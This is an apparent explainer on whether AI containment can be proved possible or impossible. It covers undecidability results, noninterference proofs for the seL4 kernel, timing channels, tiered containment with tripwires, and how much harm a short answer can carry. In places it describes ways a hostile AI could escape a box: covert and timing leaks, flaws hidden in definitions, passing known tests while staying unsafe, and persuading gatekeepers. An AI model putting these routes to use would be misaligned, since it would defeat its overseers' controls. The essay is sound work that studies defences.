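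At the end of the dialogue, Alice asks whether the box could also suggest theorems, such as a design for an AI that reliably passes its goals on to its successors. Bob fears that a hostile AI would hide a deadly trick in the design. The Riemann proof didn't carry this danger because people had written and vetted the statement long before Claude proved it. A theorem about a new kind of AI would need new definitions of words like "goal" and "successor". A verifier can confirm that the theorem follows from those definitions, but only people can judge whether the definitions mean what they should. A hostile AI that wrote them would have every reason to hide the flaws.

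## Has it been proved that containment is impossible?

In Alice's last design, a program checks one proof of one theorem. A much more general program would determine from any AI's code, before anyone ran it, whether the AI would harm people. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that nobody can write such a program.

The press releases made the result sound broader. The Max Planck Society titled its release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the researchers had shown control to be impossible. The theorem is correct, but it is about something much narrower than control.

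### The halting problem

A program that counts to ten will stop, or "halt", while a program that keeps adding one to a number will run forever. The halting problem is to work out, from the text of a program T and its input I, whether T halts when run on I. Running T is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem for every T and I. Suppose somebody has written a program Halt(T, I) that always finishes, and outputs "yes" if T halts on I and "no" if it doesn't. A program is a piece of text, so it can be its own input. We can therefore use Halt to build another program, Contrary, which works like this:

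1. Take the text of a program T, and use Halt to find out whether T halts when its input is its own text.
2. If Halt outputs "yes", loop forever.
3. If Halt outputs "no", stop.

When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops forever if Halt outputs "yes" and stops if Halt outputs "no", so Halt is wrong either way. Any version of Halt therefore gets at least one program wrong. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare Halt to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue becomes wrong as soon as one author looks up their book's entry and does the opposite.

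A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program can answer it correctly for every input. The halting problem is the standard example, and the usual way to prove another question undecidable is to show that answering it would also solve the halting problem.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues consider a program R and an input D, which may be as complicated as the state of the world. They define two functions:

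- Harm(R, D) outputs TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm(R, D) is TRUE, and allows it if Harm(R, D) is FALSE.

To show that Harm cannot exist, they invent a two-line program called HaltHarm(T, I). It runs T on I, and then it runs HarmHumans(), an instruction that harms people and takes a finite time. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) exists, always finishes and is always right.
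2. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine is cut off from the outside world.
3. HaltHarm(T, I) therefore harms people only if it gets to its second line, which happens exactly when T halts on I.
4. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) outputs TRUE if T halts on I, and FALSE if it doesn't.
5. That would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. Harm therefore does not exist.

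Control cannot exist either, since anyone who had it could recover Harm by watching which runs it allowed.

None of these steps involves intelligence. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its programming language contains at least one instruction that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every case.

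The proof had already appeared in a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), and hardly changed over the next five years, but the claims around it became more modest. The preprint called containment impossible in principle, while the published abstract says this only of "total containment". The published version adds that people make progress on incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions, so the best case is a checker with a very small but nonzero error rate.

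The thought experiment that introduces the proof changed too. In the preprint, the AI's makers have written a perfect set of control rules and want to know whether the rules guarantee containment. In the published version, they already have a perfect box and want to know whether experts could verify that the AI inside is harmless before letting it out. The published version therefore doesn't show that the AI would break out. The second step of the proof also assumes a perfectly sealed computation. Yudkowsky used the example of a circuit that turns itself into a radio to argue that real computers are not perfectly sealed.

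### One checker for every program

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They objected that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

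Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show how hard such problems are, but the example ended up supporting CSER. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all those with the same number of states. Finding busy beavers in general is undecidable. For five states, the record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 machines remained that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, so the undecidability of the general problem did not prevent people from solving this case. The six-state record was already more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps, though, so nobody should expect every case to be solved.

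CSER's distinction between one program and all programs needs refining, because HaltHarm is itself a single program and nobody can predict what it will do on every input. An AI that takes its input from the world could be equally unpredictable, which is roughly what Alfonseca and colleagues assume. Developers therefore need to choose a program that they can show to be safe on every input it might receive. The theorem leaves open whether they can find one that is also useful.

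### A checker that may refuse

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". A strategy that blocks every program harms nobody, but it doesn't count as containment under this definition because it also blocks harmless programs.

Suppose instead that a checker can output "safe", "harmful" or "refuse". It simulates a program for up to 1,000 steps, with HarmHumans() disconnected. It outputs "harmful" if the program reaches HarmHumans(), "safe" if the program finishes without reaching it, and "refuse" if neither happens within that limit. The operators run only the programs it labels "safe".

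| Program | What it would do | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Print "hello" and stop. | No harm | Safe |
| Count to 100, then run HarmHumans(). | Harm | Harmful |
| Count to a million, then run HarmHumans(). | Harm | Refuse |
| Look for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and run HarmHumans() after finding one. | No harm, because there is no counterexample | Refuse |

This checker always finishes and never gives a wrong label, so no harmful program ever runs. With a limit of ten million steps instead of 1,000, it would also label the million-counting program correctly. No limit would help with the search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, because that search goes on forever. But the checker could also accept any program that comes with a formal proof that it never reaches HarmHumans(), and mathematicians have proved the theorem.

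Such a checker will always refuse some harmless programs, however much people improve it. If it refused only harmful ones, it would compute Harm(R, D), which is impossible. But the theorem does not require the checker to approve any harmful programs, so the "positive error rate" in the published paper could consist entirely of harmless programs that never get to run.

### Would the restrictions make the AI useless?

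Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that such restrictions are no use for containing a superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change will need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

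A general programming language doesn't seem to be an obstacle. Many harmless programs are written in such languages, and engineers have to verify only the program they wrote, not every program the language allows. CSER adds that an AI could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs inside itself, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

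Even if an AI runs arbitrary programs, it may be possible to predict whether it will cause harm. In the proof, running T on I is harmless for every T, because T cannot reach HarmHumans(). Similarly, a web browser runs whatever code a website sends, and its makers try to ensure that this code cannot delete the user's files. If they succeed, we can know that the files are safe without predicting what the code will do. Whether harm will occur becomes undecidable again only if the result of an arbitrary computation can trigger it, which a box is supposed to prevent.

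The reply is stronger as a practical point. A useful AI has some connection to the world, if only through its answers, and a checker strict enough to be safe might refuse almost everything worth running. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes this problem for a scheme in which an AI must attach a formal proof of safety to each action. The checking is fast, but the AI can't take a safe action if the proof would be too long. A theorem about all possible programs gives almost no information about how much usefulness this would sacrifice, because that depends on the programs people want to run.

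### Machines that always halt

The halting problem requires programs that may run forever on unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A computer with M bits can be in at most 2<sup>M</sup> different states, and if it returns to an earlier state without receiving new input, it will repeat the same steps forever. Anyone who watches it for 2<sup>M</sup> steps will therefore learn whether it halts. But even with 1,000 bits, far less than the memory of a cheap watch, that is about 10<sup>301</sup> steps.

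Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always halt after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does this, because it passes each input through a fixed number of layers. If the input is L bits long, whether the network ever misbehaves is decidable, because a checker could test its output on all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs. But this would take far too much computation in practice. An input of 300 bits, less than a line of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

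Melo and colleagues also offer an alternative that takes less work, which is to check each output as it appears and ignore inputs that never arrive. A second program, the judge, either lets the output through or replaces it with a stock answer known to be acceptable. This is another version of the checker that refuses, and it works for any network that always halts, provided the judge can recognise a bad output. Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

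The guarantee can also disappear when developers turn a network into an agent. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that an agent runs the network repeatedly in a loop, which may never end even though each run does. A counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of runs restores the guarantee. But a judge that checks one output at a time could still miss a harmful plan made up of many harmless-looking outputs.

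According to the title of the 2025 paper, halting machines "resolve" the undecidability of alignment. Melo and colleagues are more careful in the 2024 version, noting that a machine that always halts may still be misaligned. Halting only makes it possible in principle to determine whether the machine is aligned. They suggest that a limit of about 2<sup>80</sup> steps is tractable, but a million computers each checking a billion steps per second would need 38 years to check that many.

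Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting the question to finite machines does not remove the difficulty. Checking one fixed machine is decidable, but in the worst case it is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Certifying every possible finite machine would again be undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The proof idea is that a grid can record the complete run of a program T, with one row for each step and one column for each cell of the tape. For any T, there is a logical statement that fits a finite grid only if the grid records a run of T that halts. Such a grid exists exactly when T halts, so a general method for deciding whether such a grid exists would solve the halting problem.

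The first half of this reply is a real obstacle, but the second matters less than it seems. A laboratory has to check only one computer, not every possible one. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI that modifies itself may become a different finite system from the one the laboratory checked. But if it rewrites itself inside the same computer, its code is part of the memory, and the 2<sup>M</sup> states already include every version it could become. It escapes the analysis only by getting more hardware, which is one of the things a box is meant to prevent.

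### Harm is not a property of code

The proof represents harm as a labelled instruction. A real AI might instead print a recipe that could cure one patient and poison another. Whether it hurts anyone depends on who reads it, whether they follow it and what the ingredients do to the human body.

A checker would therefore need a world-model, a way of predicting what will follow from each output. Someone who could solve the halting problem would know whether the AI would ever print the recipe, but not what would happen to the people who used it. Alfonseca and colleagues formally cover this by including the state of the world in the input D, but nobody can supply that input. The theorem leaves out this difficulty, which may well be the harder one, because neither a time limit nor a smaller memory reduces it.

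### Rice's theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, a more general result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It is about the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. If some programs compute functions with a certain property and others don't, no single checker can decide for every program whether its function has that property. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one password, or for every pair of programs whether they halt on the same inputs.

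The proof starts with a program Q that has the property, and assumes that a program that loops forever on every input lacks it. (If the looping program has the property, we choose a Q that lacks it, and the same argument works in reverse.) For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, and then runs Q on whatever input the new program was given. The new program computes the same function as Q if T halts on I, and otherwise loops forever on every input, so it has the property exactly when T halts on I. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. HaltHarm is built the same way, with harm in place of Q.

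Alfonseca and colleagues infer from Rice's theorem that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem applies only to what a program computes, not to how it computes it. A checker can easily decide, for instance, whether a program has fewer than 100 states. Fox argues that intelligence seems to depend partly on speed. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, it would compute the same function, but people would be less inclined to call it intelligent. If he is right, Rice's theorem does not settle whether intelligence is decidable.

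Fox argues that containment depends on more than the function a program computes. A program could write a secret in its memory, erase it and then print something harmless. Anyone watching the memory would learn the secret, although the program computes the same function as one that never wrote it down. Fox concludes that whether containment is decidable remains an open question.

This conclusion is less convincing. The main proof in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper does not use Rice's theorem, and its method seems to work on Fox's definition too. A program that runs T on I without leaking anything, and then prints a secret, is contained only if T never halts. So unless something about T makes it impossible to run without a leak, containment as Fox defines it is also undecidable.

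### Claims about AI that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions on how the rewriting works, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can receive lasting certification.

That conclusion goes too far, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every self-modifying program. Some of these programs are easy to check. For example, a program could rewrite itself every midnight so that it prints "good morning" one day and "bonjour" the next. It never stops changing what it computes, but anyone who reads the code can see that it will only ever alternate between those two greetings. Developers could still build an AI that makes only certain kinds of change,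 and prove that those changes are safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement.

His result about testing is simpler and more useful. Suppose that on day t the testers try every input from 0 to t. A system could behave perfectly on all of those inputs and badly on input t + 1, then update itself overnight so that it behaves badly only on the input after the next day's tests. It would pass every test without ever being safe. This works only if the tests are known in advance, which is why Armstrong wanted testers to pick their sample only after the AI had answered.

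Stronger claims continue to appear. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use undecidability to argue that misalignment is inevitable, and propose letting AI agents with different goals keep each other in check. They had AI models debate ten ethical questions, and found that openly available models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. This may be evidence about debates, but not about whether the agents would stop each other from doing harm. Undecidability alone also doesn't show that misalignment is inevitable. Even if no method can sort every agent into aligned and misaligned, it doesn't follow that any particular agent is misaligned. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, likewise treats the 2021 theorem as a proof that perfect containment is impossible. Her practical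 advice is to manage the risks instead of demanding certainty, which would be sensible even without the theorem.

### Predicting moves and bounding outcomes

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has a different argument that does depend on superior intelligence. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he set out to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. If a person could predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the prediction is impossible.

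The proof condenses the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's cognitive uncontainability. It can't show that every decision is unpredictable, since anyone can predict what an honest superintelligence will say when asked for seven times eight. It also depends on how "smart" is defined. With enough paper and a few billion years, a clerk could work through the AI's program by hand and predict each action without understanding any of them. If that doesn't make the clerk as smart as the AI, then predicting the AI correctly doesn't require matching its intelligence, and the proof fails. Yampolskiy could answer that the prediction has to arrive in time to be useful, which is reasonable, but then the proof is partly about speed.

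The most important gap in Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability is that he does not show that safety requires predicting an AI's steps. People can sometimes rule out a result without foreseeing any of the moves. In chess, for example, a king and bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, whatever moves are played. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, but he still concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

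### What this has to do with Yudkowsky

The theorem does not address Yudkowsky's argument that a smarter mind could persuade a weaker one to release it. The proof uses HaltHarm, a two-line program that has no goals and communicates with no one, and T, the program it runs, could simply add numbers. The theorem would hold even if every gatekeeper always refused, and a way around the halting problem would not make gatekeepers harder to persuade.

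The proof applies equally to ordinary software because it does not depend on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't indirectly launch nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day, confident that it won't. They doubt that people could be so confident about a superintelligence, partly because learning systems change in ways that are hard to foresee. That is a good reason for doubt, but they accept that computability theory cannot settle the question.

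Some writers have combined the two arguments. Fox cites Yudkowsky's games, along with Justin Corwin's, as reasons to expect that containment is undecidable. But undecidability depends on what algorithms can do, and the games are only evidence about how people behave, such as a gatekeeper giving in after two hours of typing.

Yudkowsky did not claim to have a theorem. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes him distinguishing two meanings of "impossible", one being a mathematical proof from stated axioms and the other "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky wrote that he had only ever used the word in the second sense. In another passage Yampolskiy quotes, he warned against declaring friendly AI impossible in theory, because such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and one counterexample would refute it. The same warning applies to boxes, since a working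 box would prove Yudkowsky wrong about boxing without contradicting Turing.

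## Can a box be proved to have no leaks?

The undecidability theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but the makers of a box need a proof about only one machine. To prove that it has no leaks, they first need to define a leak. Lampson worked from a short list of examples and doubted that there was a rigorous way to find the rest. In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer replaced the list with a definition.

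### Noninterference

Suppose two users, High and Low, share a computer, and Low must learn nothing about what High does. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from the two of them, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without High's commands. High does not interfere with Low if, for every *w*,

view(run(*w*)) = view(run(purge(*w*)))

Here run(*w*) is the state the computer reaches by carrying out *w* from its starting state, and view is everything Low can see in that state. In words, Low must see exactly what Low would have seen if High had done nothing. Goguen and Meseguer called this property noninterference.

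For example, suppose the computer numbers print jobs in order of arrival. High prints two documents, then Low prints one, which the computer reports to Low as job 3. It would have been job 1 without High's commands, so High interferes with Low, even though nobody designed job numbers to carry messages. If the computer keeps a separate count for each user, Low sees job 1 whether or not High has printed anything.

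For a box, the AI is High and the outside world is Low. With this definition, the builders don't have to list every channel, because a leak through a bill, a file lock or something nobody has thought of would violate the same equation.

There are infinitely many sequences of commands, so nobody can test them all. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents a version of Goguen and Meseguer's solution, the "unwinding theorem", which requires checking only single steps. Call two states "alike" if Low cannot tell them apart. The system is secure if it meets three conditions:

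1. Low gets the same output in any two states that are alike.
2. Each of High's commands leaves the system in a state that is alike to the one before.
3. Any command, given in two states that are alike, leads to two states that are alike.

To see why, imagine two copies of the computer that start in the same state, one running *w* and the other purge(*w*). A command from High runs only on the first copy, and by condition 2 the copies remain alike. A command from Low runs on both, and by condition 3 they remain alike. They are therefore alike at the end, so by condition 1 Low sees the same thing on both.

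A box that fully met this definition would be useless, because the AI couldn't affect anyone outside, even by answering a question. Rushby's paper deals with a similar problem in an encryption device. Messages have to get from the secret side to the public side, but only through the encryption unit or, for addresses, through a bypass. A box could have a similar rule that the AI may affect the world only through a filter, such as Alice's proof verifier.

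Researchers struggled to define this weaker property. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was wrong, and Rushby argued that a later theorem by other researchers was wrong too. He had a computer check his own theorem. A proof of this kind shows that everything passes through the filter, but Rushby notes that specifying what the filter must do is a separate problem. That problem includes whether the AI can persuade its gatekeeper.

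### Leaks through time

The definition covers only what Low can see in the model. Purdue's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, lists among its implicit assumptions that the only way to get information is through the model's outputs. In the printing example with separate counts, Low always sees job 1, but the page may come out later if High has just sent a long document. If the model has no clock, the equation still holds, but Low can learn something about High's activity by timing the page with a watch.

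This is a timing channel, which *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains exists wherever the timing of observable events depends on secret information. In 1975 the security researcher Steven Lipner suggested that each user should see only a virtual time that depends on their own activity. According to Purdue's slides on his paper, it was unclear whether this was possible, since users also have a sense of time from outside the system. The slides add that closing such channels seemed to slow the computer down unreasonably.

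Lampson had proposed a different remedy called masking. The person who runs the untrusted program decides in advance what the covert channels will show, and the operating system enforces that decision, for instance by slowing the program down. Alice does this when she releases every answer at a fixed moment. Where masking requires too many resources, Lampson suggested a less demanding option, limiting how much the channel can carry.

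### A kernel with a proof

The kernel of an operating system is the core program that controls which other programs can use which parts of the computer. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) presents a proof that seL4, a very small kernel, enforces a form of noninterference. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that people run, whereas earlier proofs of this kind covered only hand-written models of a kernel.

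In their proof, Murray and colleagues consider an attacker much like a boxed AI. They assume that every program running on the kernel after start-up is malicious, that all these programs cooperate, and that they know the kernel's code and configuration. The kernel separates the programs into partitions, and a policy lists which partitions may send information to which. The theorem is that a partition's contents can depend only on the scheduler and on partitions that the policy allows to influence it. The scheduler gives each partition turns of fixed length in a fixed order.

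They first proved this for an abstract, roughly 5,000-line description of the kernel, then extended the result to the C code. An earlier proof had already shown that the C code never does anything the description forbids, and their version of noninterference carries over from a description to any code that implements it. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the reasoning.

The work also exposed possible leaks, including some that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One possible leak arose because seL4 deletes an object only when the last reference to it disappears, so the effect of deleting a reference could depend on whether other partitions held references to the same object. Murray and colleagues closed this leak with a rule about how to set up the system, and then had to prove that the rule was enough.

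Yudkowsky's fourth premise was that a physical machine has channels its builders did not list. seL4 is an example, but it also shows that builders can find a channel without thinking of it first. If they try to prove noninterference and the model contains a leak, the proof will fail at the leak.

### What the proof leaves out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorem applies to a real computer. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The model also has to include every relevant information channel, about which the developers write, "We know this not to be the case."

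Timing is the best-known omission. Processors save time by keeping recently used data in fast stores, so one program's activity can affect how fast another runs. To prevent this, the hardware must either divide each store between the programs or let the kernel reset it before switching programs. After a reset, the kernel must wait until a fixed time before running the next program, so that the length of the reset reveals nothing. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that common processors had no way to reset some of these stores, which made some timing channels impossible to close.

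Researchers in Sydney and Zurich have since developed a processor with the missing features. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work on extending seL4's information-flow proofs to cover timing. Sison's 2026 account shows that this work is still under way, more than fifty years after Lampson pointed out that a program could signal by slowing down others running alongside it.

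seL4's proof is also about a much simpler computer than an AI would use. It assumes one processor in a physically secure place, while large models run on many machines full of graphics processors. Babcock and colleagues warn that these chips need low-level access to the hardware and have complicated control software. They also normally read and write memory directly, which the proof rules out unless someone verifies the software that controls them.

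The makers of a box might be able to avoid verifying the AI's own computers by putting a small verified machine on the only cable between those computers and the outside world, and treating everything behind it as hostile. The proof would then cover all the traffic on the cable, however complicated the AI's hardware was. It wouldn't cover heat, sound or radio waves, which walls and metal cages would have to block.

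Murray and colleagues point out that attackers have broken many systems with published security proofs. They give three possible reasons: the proof is invalid, its assumptions are false, or the property it establishes is weaker than people think. Machine checking almost eliminates invalid proofs, but Yudkowsky's example of transistors that act as a radio involves a false assumption. The model assumes that transistors only store and process bits, so a proof about the model cannot rule out transmissions by real transistors.

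Engineers can add time, or even radio waves, to the model and prove that the larger model has no leaks. This would make Yudkowsky's premise less worrying, but it would not refute it, because no proof can show that the model includes all the relevant physics. The seL4 developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, but reply that checking a short list of assumptions is much easier than checking thousands of lines of code, which seems right. Some of the assumptions are ordinary. For example, the theorem applies only if somebody has configured the system correctly, and in several of the 2026 incidents somebody had connected a test to the internet by mistake.

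### The leakproof world

*The leakproof singularity* (2009), an account of a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes his proposal to isolate AI more completely by creating it inside simulated worlds. The AI would get no input from outside and have no way to discover that its world was a simulation. Its makers would proceed slowly and could, in principle, watch how it behaved in many simulated worlds before giving it access to the real one.

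In 2010 Chalmers concluded that a completely leakproof world would be impossible, or at least pointless. If no information gets out, nobody can learn whether the AI is safe or benefit from its discoveries. Observing the AI lets information out, and what people see may change what they do. A box that fully satisfies noninterference has the same problem.

Noninterference need not hold in both directions. In Chalmers's design, information flows from the AI to its observers, but the AI cannot see how they react. The AI would therefore get no replies to learn from and might not know it was being observed.

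This would be hard to maintain. If the observers dislike what they see, they will change the AI or start again, so the version they keep will partly reflect their reactions. The simulated world might also contain clues about its designers. Babcock and colleagues would like a guarantee that a full description of the virtual world reveals nothing significant about the real world, but they doubt that anyone can get such a guarantee. They contrast Yudkowsky's view that a little data could reveal a great deal with AI entrepreneur Dileep George's argument that learning about the world takes a lot of gradual observation.

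This disagreement hardly matters for today's language models, because they learn from human writing before anyone boxes them. Chalmers's design would need an AI that had learned everything inside the simulation.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) replied to Chalmers by trying to make the leaks safer. He defined an AI version of Lampson's confinement problem and proposed a protocol for communicating with the AI. According to Babcock and colleagues, he classifies communication by how much information passes, proposes "safe questions", and includes a way to stop the AI from hiding messages in its answers. Yampolskiy claimed only that a more secure environment might delay the harm while people benefited from the AI. This answers the objection that confinement is pointless, since an imperfect box can still be useful, but it means accepting that the box isn't leakproof.

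### Light, medium and heavy containment

Yampolskiy later worked with James Babcock and János Kramár on a more practical approach. In *The AGI Containment Problem* and the fuller guidelines that followed it, they considered how much inconvenience developers would tolerate as well as what a superintelligence might do. The guidelines describe three levels of containment:

| Level | When developers might use it | Acceptable cost | Examples |
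|---|---|---|---|
| Light | They don't expect to reach human-level AI, but might do so without noticing. | Very little | Firewalls, virtual machines, software that restricts what a program can do |
| Medium | They know that the AI may be near human level. | Costs of the same order of magnitude as without containment | Preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, outside supervision tested with drills |
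| Heavy | They think the AI may be superintelligent. | Very high | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, computation on data that stays encrypted, a data centre somewhere very hard to reach |

Only heavy containment requires strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around it. Babcock and colleagues think competition would probably rule out heavy containment, because anyone who used it would fall behind. So developers are least likely to use the kind of box that is most likely to come with a proof.

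The guidelines divide the work into seven problems: what the AI might try, how much inconvenience is acceptable, which barriers to use, what information to keep from the AI, how to protect the staff, how to detect trouble, and how to stay safe when one part fails. For detection, Babcock and colleagues suggested tripwires, which shut the AI down if something looks wrong. A tripwire might react to the AI's plans, such as an intention to deceive, or to a technical event, such as the program changing its own code. They thought it was too early to design tripwires for plans, since nobody knew which algorithms a future AI would use.

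In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby object that containment mechanisms are "stovepiped", meaning developed separately and not integrated. They argue that this leaves isolated pockets of vulnerability and prevents the parts from sharing information. In an earlier paper, *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (2018), Pittman and Soboleski complained that the field had too many conflicting definitions and proposed a common vocabulary with three basic kinds of agent: humans, the AI and the digital world in which they meet.

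The criticism is partly unfair to Babcock and colleagues, who recommend layering several different barriers, so that an AI that broke through one would face another and might set off an alarm. But combining the parts creates a problem. If an alarm sends the staff a detailed report of what the AI was doing, it gives the AI a new way to send them messages, which a proof about the barrier alone would miss. Babcock and colleagues noticed this and suggested that alarms might have to censor the details.

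Pittman and colleagues do not fix this problem. They draw on the philosopher Jean Baudrillard and on pairs of neural networks trained against each other, and suggest that a narrower AI might act as gatekeeper. They don't test a container or show how to combine two mechanisms safely. Pittman and Soboleski's shared vocabulary would make a box easier to describe, but they left validating the vocabulary for later.

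### Provably safe systems

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed basing AI safety in general on proof. People would write down the properties a system must have. A powerful AI would then write the system together with a proof that it has those properties, and a simple checker would verify the proof. The hardware would run only systems with a valid proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI, as with Alice's verifier.

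It is hard to decide what to prove. seL4 shows that people can prove statements about a computer like "No message leaves this machine except through this port." "This medicine will not harm anyone" is harder to prove because it depends on human bodies, which no formal model fully describes. Proofs about physical systems also rest on assumptions that may be false, since someone might tamper with the hardware that is supposed to check the proofs.

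Another objection is that nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI could help turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify. A box doesn't need this, because the seL4 theorem assumes that every program inside is hostile. Containment is therefore one of the easier uses of their proposal, but it doesn't settle what effects the AI's permitted answers might have.

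The amount of work required used to be a serious objection too. The proof that seL4's C code matches its description took about 25 person-years, or more than half a working day for each line of code. The information-flow proof took another 51 person-months and ran to 27,756 lines. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in 2026 is about 600 times as long. This comparison is rough, since the two proofs are in different languages and about very different subjects, but it shows that a proof can now be feasible even if it would take people decades to write.

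People still have to decide which statements they need proved. Sison gives an example from seL4, whose reference manual explains in English what happens when a program asks the kernel for something. Programmers rely on those explanations, but nobody had proved that the kernel's formal description matches them. Researchers have nearly finished proving this for a few cases. An AI could probably speed up the rest, but someone would have to check that the formal statements have the same meaning as the manual.

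Making proofs easier to write also doesn't supply missing facts about the hardware. On older processors that cannot reset some of their stores of recent data, the kernel can instead try to fill them with known data before each switch. Sison's group found that they could not verify this method without an accurate model of how the processor chooses which data to discard. Manufacturers would have to reveal the internal design of their chips to provide one, even if an AI wrote the proof.

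## How much harm can pass through a narrow answer?

Suppose a box lets out only a single answer of n bits. A hostile AI can then only choose among 2<sup>n</sup> possible answers. Shorter answers are presumably safer, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### The worst answer and the average answer

Imagine that coin flips chose every bit of the answer, and that people treated the result exactly as if it had come from the AI. Let q be the probability that this would cause a disaster. The AI is more dangerous than the coin because it can pick the worst answer, but only up to a point:

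1. Fix the state of the world, including any facts that the AI knows and its makers don't. In that state, each answer has some probability of causing a disaster.
2. The coin's probability of causing a disaster is the average over all the answers, which is the sum of their probabilities divided by 2<sup>n</sup>.
3. The worst answer's probability is one of the terms in that sum, so it can't be larger than the sum, which is 2<sup>n</sup> times the coin's probability.
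4. This is true in every state of the world, so it is also true on average over all the states that might be the real one.

Therefore:

probability that the AI causes a disaster ≤ 2<sup>n</sup> × q

The bound holds however much the AI knows. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 answers is deadly, and that only the AI can tell which. Ten coin flips would select the deadly answer one time in 1,024, while the AI can select it every time. The AI is then 1,024 times as dangerous as the coin, which is the maximum for a ten-bit answer.

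If q is one in a billion, an AI limited to a ten-bit answer has at most about a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. With twenty bits the limit is about one in a thousand. With thirty bits, 2<sup>n</sup> × q is slightly more than 1, so there is no guarantee. A thirty-bit answer may still be safe, because it holds less than four characters of ordinary computer text, and it is hard to see how an AI could persuade anyone to open the box with three letters.

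People disagree about how long a message would have to be to persuade someone to release an AI. In a comment on Terrisse (2023), *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a reader suggested that 2<sup>16</sup> bits might not be enough. Terrisse replied that this is 8,192 characters, far more than enough, and expected even 256 bits, or 32 characters, to be too many. For the bound to guarantee anything at 256 bits, q would have to be below one in 10<sup>77</sup>, and nobody can estimate a probability that small. Beyond a few dozen bits, the argument therefore depends again on whether the message could persuade someone.

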